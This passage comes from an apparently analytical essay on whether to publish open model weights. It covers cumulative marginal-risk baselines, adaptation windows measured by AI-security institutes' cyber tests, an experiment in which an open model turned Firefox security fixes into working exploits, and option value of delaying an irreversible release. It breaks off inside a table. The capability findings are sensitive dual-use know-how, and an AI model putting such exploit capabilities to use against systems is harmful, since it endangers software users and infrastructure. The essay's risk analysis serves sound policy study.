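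A hosted model is also a poor baseline for a permanent release because its provider can change or withdraw it. If someone had published an open-weight model exactly as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 on 11 June 2026, the release would have seemed to add only unmonitored access to abilities that were already available. A day later Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, and the open model would have been the only way to get those abilities. When Fable 5 returned in July with a better classifier, the gap between monitored and unmonitored access would have been wider than on the day of release. A developer of open weights should therefore ask what else will be available for as long as its own model is dangerous, though this is much harder to know than what is available today.

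### How small steps add up

The ratchet objection is that judging each release against the models already available can let the total risk climb without limit, even when every assessment is accurate. Each irreversible release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can reach a level of risk that nobody would have approved in a single step.

For example, a regulator might allow any release that adds no more than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack. The chance starts at 1%, and five developers in turn release models that each add 1.5 points.

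| Release | Chance before | Added by this release | Chance after | Total added so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5 points | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 4% | 3 points |
| 3 | 4% | 1.5 points | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5 points | 7% | 6 points |
| 5 | 7% | 1.5 points | 8.5% | 7.5 points |

All five pass, and the total rises by 7.5 points. The regulator would have rejected a single release that added that much, because 7.5 points is nearly four times the limit.

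The total risk can rise even faster if the limit on each release is a proportion of the existing risk. Ten releases that each increase the total risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline, and calls it "bad risk management policy" to judge an open-weight release against the previous one.

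Real assessments are also too imprecise to reliably detect a small increase. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, were consistent with anything from AI hindering them to AI more than doubling their chance of success on a typical task. With tests this imprecise, several developers in a row could truthfully report finding no clear increase.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the idea of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks, and compares AI developers to laboratories doing dangerous research on viruses. An example adapted from the discussion below the post shows how a developer looks safer when the others are more reckless. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage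 points.

But 3.2 points does measure what the third developer could achieve by stopping. A developer deciding on a release also needs to ask whether the situation is acceptable, which that figure doesn't measure.

Even if the ratchet objection is right, the fifth release in the table was not necessarily a mistake. The five models together might bring benefits worth an extra 7.5 points of risk, and better defences might have lowered the total between releases. The problem is that the regulator decided five times whether to accept another 1.5 points, but never considered whether to accept a total of 8.5%.

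Such a mistake is much more serious when a release cannot be reversed. If the five models were hosted, a regulator alarmed by the total could order the providers to tighten their safeguards or shut the models down, and the chance of an attack would fall back towards 1%. If people had downloaded the models, the regulator could block a sixth release and pay for better defences, but it could not lower the baseline by removing the first five.

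Other industries can safely judge new equipment by comparing it with old equipment, partly because they can retire the old equipment. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. Under that rule, a railway gets safer as it replaces its trains. A safer open-weight model does not replace the dangerous one before it, because attackers can keep using the old one.

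Williams and colleagues report that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. A company that relaxes safeguards on a hosted model can restore them later. Using a baseline that shifts with competitors' releases is more dangerous when a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

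### Ways to stop the ratchet

One remedy is to measure every release against the technology of the same date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a moving one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. With a fixed baseline and the same 2-point limit, only the first release in the table would pass.

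But a fixed baseline would also block a sixth model that added nothing, because the total would already be 7.5 points above the starting level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries that fixed standards could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also accepts that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", and it does not choose between the two.

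A fixed baseline, such as the world without language models, gets harder to estimate over time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, past cases and expert opinion, then calculates how much risk the models add. That works while the period before language models is recent. By 2035, an assessor would have to guess how criminals would have behaved if AI had been unavailable for the previous decade.

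A regulator could instead set an absolute ceiling on the total risk to society and reject any release that would exceed it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that organisations in other industries routinely estimate a risk and compare it with a limit set in advance. With a ceiling of 5%, the third release in the table would fail. But nobody can measure the total risk well enough to know when it reaches 5%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' cybersecurity thresholds into extra expected harm per year under different release conditions, but all its numbers are illustrative guesses.

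Developers can also loosen risk limits they set themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, reports that one developer replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models it rated as high risk. The developer disclosed the change and still required mitigations that would reduce the risk to a moderate level. That could be a reasonable revision for a hosted model, but for open weights it would depend on safeguards that others can remove.

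The third option is a cumulative budget, which limits the total that all releases may add. A budget of 5 points would allow three of the five releases and leave half a point unused. Tse and colleagues propose a looser version in which each developer periodically reviews whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold. But each release in the table came from a different developer, so each developer would find only 1.5 points in its own record. A budget covering all developers would need someone to add up their releases and divide the allowance among them. It would also give developers a reason to hurry, since the earliest releases would use up the allowance.

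Another problem with an annual budget for permanent releases is that the risk from each release carries over into later years. A government that sets an annual limit on a pollutant can rely on some of last year's emissions breaking down. Downloaded weights don't decay, so a new allowance each year would only slow the rise in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They could do that for hosted models by restoring safeguards or withdrawing access, but reducing the risk from weights already in circulation would require better defences.

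## Resilience strategies and the time they need

Some researchers expect dangerous AI capabilities to spread whatever any single developer decides, so they would rely on better defences from the start. They want governments and companies to use the time before the capabilities spread to make society harder to harm. These resilience strategies challenge the fifth premise of the argument for restraint, that defences may be inadequate. If the defences against a model will be ready in time and will keep working, its developer has much less reason to withhold it.

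### The case for planning on diffusion

A government can try to influence which capabilities developers create and who gets them, or it can help society cope with capabilities that have already spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call the second approach adaptation and compare it with preparing for a warmer climate while also cutting emissions. They expect controls on developers to become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. To control a fixed level of capability, a government would have to supervise ever smaller organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals.

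Controls also block good uses. Removing virology knowledge from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it might also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Their example is a criminal who uses deceptive emails written by AI to get into a company's computers. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by hiding staff contact details or threatening punishment. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to spot such emails. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is in, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that buyers of the stolen files cannot trust them.

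*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, gives the most detailed account of how to use the time available to prepare. Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", which ends when anyone can download a model with the capability.

Toner's argument depends on the same falling costs. A government has a reasonable chance of tracking who can build the newest leading model. But a model needs only a fixed level of capability to help a novice attack a power grid, and more people can build such a model every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and their controls would become more intrusive and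 less effective.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear technology has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and even military confrontation, even though the technology depends on uranium, a scarce material. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping powerful AI in a few hands also creates single points of failure and so makes society more fragile.

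If a capability will spread eventually, that is a good reason to prepare for it but a much weaker reason to spread it today. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on developers. Toner wants leading models to stay private for months or years before open equivalents appear, because that delay gives defenders time to adapt. A developer that published the weights of the world's most capable model would give them no such time.

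### How long the window lasts

The best measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones concern cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

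One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 tasks, each on a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 needed at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

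The other test, "The Last Ones", measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even when it was released. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.

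AISI gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had only a few of them. When a model got stuck, AISI also could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The networks had no defenders to respond and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than the measured one.

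AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model, so the window may differ between fields.

### The test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. The model came out on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to post the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

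On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test, the institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can make the target run any code. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

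Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The first model to do so was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose success AISI had reported in April. By that measure the window lasted less than four months. But the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, so measured by reliability, the window was still open. The right standard depends on the attacker. A 10% success rate is enough for someone willing to break into any of a hundred careless companies. Someone targeting one particular company would need about 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of success, and a real company might notice the early failures.

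The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain the weak results. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 a lot about programming but little about attacks. If this hypothesis is right, safeguards on hosted models can give everyone more time to prepare, although later open models soon did much better.

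### Open models released since August

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay for extra safety tests. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic found that it produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

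In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a longer gap for the same model, using an index of cyber ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Nobody has shown which figure is more accurate. A model can also be nearly level on one skill and far behind on another, which a single number of months doesn't show.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and posted its weights in November. The company said it had removed hacking data before releasing them (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with better security than "The Last Ones". This fits the earlier evidence that filtering data is less promising in cybersecurity than in biology.

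*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model had to start from outside, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost as much, a success rate of one in ten would mean about $420 per break-in. With so few attempts, the results cannot rule out a modest difference between the two models. These networks again had no active defenders.

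| Open-weight model | Estimate from | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | NIST, reported by AsiaOne | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI, reported by Faisal | about 4.5 |

Open models trail closed ones by roughly as long as they did in the summer, so defenders have about as much time to prepare, but for much more capable attackers. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI expects open models to reach today's closed frontier during 2027.

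People preparing for a release have to plan without knowing how much time they have. That time ends when somebody posts the weights, so researchers can only measure it afterwards.

### Defences that take days and defences that take years

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations given early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months before a similarly capable open model arrived. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Glasswing is still the clearest example of defenders deliberately using the time before an open release to prepare.

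Finding a flaw only helps once the owner has repaired it and users have installed the repair. For open-source software, the repair is often public before most users receive it, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in the Firefox browser. They gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

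Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power once the researchers had built the test environment, and their total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox now issues weekly updates, which would have been fast enough against most human attackers but are too slow against this model. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so not every product is equally exposed.

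A browser maker can respond by keeping fixes secret until they are ready to ship and by shipping them faster. Hospitals and power companies have a harder job because much of their equipment doesn't update itself, and they can't always switch it off for repairs. Toner lists the difficulty of overhauling critical infrastructure as one reason an adaptation buffer might be too short.

Biological defences take longer to develop. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. Even with enormous funding and years of earlier research on related viruses, this took 11 months, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine but about twice as long as the recent windows in cybersecurity. Vaccine developers also can't start on a new pathogen until they know what it is. They could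 use a preparation window to build factories and trial vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, both of which Toner recommends, but those projects also take years.

Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment. A government that wanted 600 million respirators and could buy 20 million a month would need two and a half years to get them all. After five months, it would have a sixth of them. Respirators also expire, so the government would have to keep buying them for as long as the threat lasted.

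Ventilation that removes germs from indoor air would work against many pathogens, including new ones, but how quickly it can be installed depends on the pace of building work. If owners improve ventilation only when they refurbish, and refurbish every 20 years, about 2% of buildings will get better air in five months. A government could pay owners to act sooner, though the work would still require enough engineers and equipment.

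The 4-to-7-month figure applies only to cyberattacks, and nobody has measured the biological window as carefully. It may be longer because laboratory work takes practical skill. But Toner argued that this window had already opened, citing a statement by OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. If some defences take five or ten years, governments have to start on them well before any model has the capability. Toner therefore values better forecasting and short delays to open releases as ways to lengthen the buffer.

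### How long the defences have to hold

A resilience strategy needs society's defences to be ready on the day a model's weights are released. Like safeguards built into the weights, those defences also have to hold for as long as someone could use copies of the weights to do serious harm.

If the defences have a chance *p*₁ of failing in the first year, *p*₂ of failing in the second if they held in the first, and so on, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The table starts with an invented chance of 2% and compares three ways it might change over time.

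| Years | Stays at 2% | Falls to 2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5%… | Halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 9% | 4% |

At a constant 2% a year, the chance of a failure within 20 years is about 33%, and given enough time a failure becomes almost certain. If the yearly chance halves each year, the total chance of a failure never rises much above 4%, however long the copies survive. In the middle column, which divides 2% by the number of the year, the yearly risk becomes tiny, but the total still approaches certainty over an immense span of time. Defences against a permanent release therefore have to improve fast enough to keep the total risk limited.

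A constant rate would be reasonable if attackers and defenders improve at the same pace, or if there is always new material to attack. The Firefox experiment gives some support for this. Mozilla repaired flaws in one version of the browser after another, and GLM-5.3 found a way into each new version because the next set of repairs revealed that version's flaws. The experiment covered only six weeks, but programmers will keep writing software with mistakes in it. Biological risk might also stay constant, because people remain vulnerable to a pathogen until they have immunity or cleaner air.

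A rapidly falling rate would be reasonable if the number of weaknesses is limited and defenders remove them for good. The same experiment also gives some support for this. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make later attacks harder. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the steep rise in newly discovered vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time. To justify halving, defenders would need to show that old systems are disappearing and that each round of attacks with the same model achieves less than the last.

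The yearly chance of failure could also rise. Toner warns that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Governments may also cut spending on defences after several quiet years. If the yearly chance starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each year, the chance of a failure within 20 years is about 70%.

Even the optimistic column describes only one release. Suppose developers publish one new dangerous model every year, each model adds a 2% chance of disaster in its first year, and that chance halves every year afterwards. In any later year, the newest model contributes 2%, the previous year's 1%, the one before that 0.5%, and so on. The combined risk levels off at nearly 4% a year, even though defenders keep reducing the risk from each model. The chance of at least one disaster within 20 years is more than half.

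### Whether time favours the defenders

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can use the models too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement that companies including NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI also signed, accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can.

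Many of the signatories sell or host AI models, but there is evidence for their point. According to The Decoder, the hosting platform Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, acknowledge that its capabilities can help people secure their systems. Open models are especially useful to defenders who can't send confidential data to an outside company, or whose legitimate work hosted models refuse to do.

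Defenders gain most when they get a capability before attackers do, as they did under Project Glasswing, and publishing the weights ends that advantage. How much defenders benefit also depends on the field. A better model can find a software flaw and write a fix within hours. In biology, it may help design a vaccine, but it can't test the vaccine on volunteers or manufacture a billion doses. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether open models help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity overall.

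Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little public sign of disaster. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", then left emergency responders overstretched. At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

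These events are hard to interpret. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, so a surge of disclosures may be a sign that adaptation is working. But a couple of months is a very short trial for a model that people can keep for decades.

Another reply is that old models become outdated. A defender with next year's model should be able to stop an attacker who uses this year's, and Toner agrees that this works to some extent in some cases. A newer model should help most when defenders keep their systems up to date. It helps much less at a factory that still runs 15-year-old software, and hardly at all against a weapon whose effects depend on human biology.

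An exploit also becomes outdated much sooner than the model that wrote it. Mozilla could make each of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox useless within days, but anyone with the weights can use the same model to attack the next version. The model remains useful to attackers until it can no longer find anything worth attacking.

### What remains when a defence fails

A resilience strategy includes measures that are still useful after an attack succeeds. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues list spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation for the victims. If a cyberattack shuts down a regional power grid, engineers with spare transformers might restore it in days instead of months. In an extreme case of election manipulation, a country could investigate openly and rerun the vote. Defenders also learn from each attack which weaknesses to deal with before the next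 one.

Governments can also make a released model harder to use for harm, even though they can't remove it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, which would deny some attackers a necessary material however good their instructions are. Governments can try to stop developers from publishing more capable models, so that defenders have to catch up with a fixed threat instead of a growing one.

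None of these measures undoes the release. If a failure shows that the defences were much weaker than everyone thought, their planners can't withdraw the model while they build better ones. They have to repair the defences while attackers who have just learned that the method works are free to try again.

The consequences of relying on resilience depend on how much harm a single failure causes. A country can survive many failures of its defences against fraud, paying compensation and improving its banks' systems after each one. It can't learn from mistakes in the same way if the first failure is a pandemic that kills millions of people. For harms on that scale, a resilience strategy needs evidence before the release that the defences exist and will last, because the model can't be recalled if they fail.

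## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

A developer that does not know whether society's defences will hold can publish a model's weights now or wait until it knows more. The sixth premise of the argument for restraint is that waiting brings useful information. In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of such information when one choice is irreversible, using forests as their examples.

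### Two forests

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to logging. Nobody knew how much future visitors would value it. The authorities could still allow logging later if the forest turned out to be worth little, but they could not restore it after logging if it turned out to be worth a lot. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of logging "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry reached a similar result about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

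The mistake they identified is to estimate the expected benefit of each choice from today's information and pick the larger, as if the decision were now or never. Waiting to cut down the forest lets people act on what they learn later, which they can't do once the forest is gone. The mistake leads people to act too soon even if they have no special dislike of risk and care only about the average outcome.

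Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying an irreversible choice when more will be known later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. Let *K* be the later payoff from keeping things as they are and *C* the later payoff from committing, both uncertain today, and let E stand for the expected value. Then:

quasi-option value = E[max(*K*, *C*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*C*])

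The first term is what someone can expect if they learn the payoffs before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they have to choose from the averages. The difference is never negative, because a person with information can always ignore it. The difference is zero if nothing they might learn would change their choice.

### A worked example

In an invented example, releasing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that society's defences are inadequate, in which case a released model causes harm of 150 in the second period, whether the developer released it in the first period or the second. The expected harm is 15, so releasing now has an expected value of 20 − 15 = 5. A developer who compares only releasing now with never releasing would therefore release.

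If the developer waits, it gives up the first period's benefit of 10. If it learns in the meantime whether the defences are adequate, it can choose to release in the second period only if they are. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than releasing immediately.

If the developer waited and learned nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. It would not release, so waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting by 9, and this increase is the quasi-option value. The net gain from waiting is only 4, because the developer gives up a release worth 5.

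The developer has reason to wait because the model is dangerous and also cannot be recalled. If the developer could recall every copy after the first period, before any harm occurred, it could release now, collect 10, and leave the model available only if the defences were adequate. That would be worth 10 + 9 = 19, and the developer would have no reason to delay.

The answer also depends heavily on how much the delay teaches:

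| What the developer learns by waiting | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the defences are adequate | 9 | 5 | Wait |
| The same, but with only a 50% chance of finding out | 4.5 | 5 | Release |
| The result of a test that detects inadequate defences half the time | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | Release |

In the two middle rows, waiting only partly settles the question. When there is a 50% chance of a definite answer, the developer knows if it has failed to get one and can hold back. An imperfect test can give false reassurance, because finding no problem only lowers the chance that the defences are inadequate from 10% to about 5%. The developer then releases the model and sometimes suffers the full loss. Most safety tests are more like the imperfect test, which in this example would have to detect inadequate defences more than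 71% of the time to make waiting worthwhile.

The theory is less clear when people can choose how much of something to do. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the consumption of a possibly toxic substance and found that expecting better science justifies cutting back early only under quite restrictive conditions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can still fail. Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, like felling the redwoods, so the original result applies fairly well.

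### Irreversible losses on both sides

Withholding a model can also do permanent harm. A patient may die of a disease that researchers could have treated sooner with the model's help. A student may abandon a project, or a few companies may gain a permanent lead.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argues that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. He writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody can have the oil during those years. A country that burns less coal to limit climate change may build more nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks, and it can't recover the money it spends on the stations.

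Irreversibility alone is also a poor guide to how much a loss matters. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. Some losses seem worse because they destroy something unique, such as a species, which no payment can replace. This favours neither releasing a model nor withholding it, since people could die from the misuse of a released model or because they lacked access to a withheld one.

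In the example, the first-period benefit of 10 should already include any lives the release would save in that period. If an immediate need, perhaps an epidemic, raised that benefit above 14, releasing now would be better than waiting. The harm from delay can also last beyond the first period. Suppose that by the second period most users depend on a few companies' hosted models, and a delayed release brings a benefit of only 5 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 4.5, slightly less than releasing now.

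The essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, warns that rules only the largest developers can satisfy might protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes the drawbacks of restricting access in a mathematical comparison of four release policies. Keeping a model hosted can cause lasting losses if someone compromises the provider, if politicians capture it, or if everyone who depends on it loses service at once. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent hosting was the best policy in about 26% of those where these losses were smallest, but in only 13% of those where they were largest. These percentages are shares of invented inputs, not probabilities, but they show that the best policy can depend on losses that advocates of restraint often leave out.

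Hosting a model reduces many of the other drawbacks of withholding its weights. A laboratory looking for a new drug can use a hosted model, so it still gets some of the benefit while the release of the weights is delayed. Delay most hurts those who need the weights themselves, such as researchers who study the inside of the model or hospitals that can't send records to an outside company. Hosting does much less to prevent a concentration of power, and may make it worse.

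A developer that releases model weights too early can't take them back, whereas one that waits too long can still publish them, though it can't recover the lost time. This favours waiting when the losses on each side are similar in size, but not when the losses from delay are much larger. Sunstein says that everything depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on all sides. Sunstein judged that the irreversible damage from climate change justified irreversible spending to prevent it.

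### Harms that only use reveals

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone cut down the forest. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". This assumption is natural for a forest's value, but some harms from AI may appear only after many people use a model. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for delay can disappear if only the irreversible step produces information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

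Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that society may learn very little by waiting. In Gans's model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, ranging from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

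Laboratory tests can miss harms and benefits that depend on how people change their behaviour. AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, then help them by giving each a tutor. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to judge without real use. Gans finds that if adoption is reversible, the need to learn from use is a reason to adopt AI faster.

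When adopting AI is irreversible, the value of waiting depends on what a government expects. If it expects AI to do more good than harm, it should start more slowly than it otherwise would, to avoid getting stuck with a bad outcome. If it expects more harm than good, and would otherwise adopt nothing, it may want to adopt a little to learn.

A developer can't release a model's weights gradually, because once one copy is public, anyone can copy it. A provider can offer a hosted model to a thousand people and then withdraw it, so Gans's case for faster adoption fits hosted models better than open weights. Gans was also mainly concerned with harms that societies have some experience of handling, such as job losses and misinformation. If the harm is a pandemic, society would learn from use only after the pandemic had begun. In the worked example, releasing now would also reveal whether the defences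 were adequate, but if they weren't, the release would cause the loss of 150.

A delay can also come too early. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue in *Technology Speed Limits* that the proposed pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. A good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, and the letter was about training models, not releasing their weights. But a pause in 2023 could not have produced evidence about models that didn't exist yet.

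*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how safety research may become outdated as models improve. If half of its value survives each unit of progress, only an eighth survives three units. Stronger models may also make later research more productive, but waiting for them leaves people exposed to dangers in the meantime. Outdated research is a smaller problem for a decision about one model's weights, because the weights don't change. What researchers learn about them stays true, although the defences and the ways of modifying the model will change.

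### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue. A developer might start with a few outside testers, then host the model for selected customers, then for everyone, and only then publish the weights. This is the best answer to the objection that developers learn nothing by waiting, because people use the model while the developer can still withdraw it. The developer can also monitor this use, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*.

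To add staging to the worked example, suppose a hosted version brings a benefit of 4 per period and does no harm. After one period, the developer can publish the weights or keep hosting. If the developer has learned by then whether the defences are adequate, the plan is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 13.4.

| What the first period reveals | Release now | Withhold, then decide | Host, then decide |
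|---|---|---|---|
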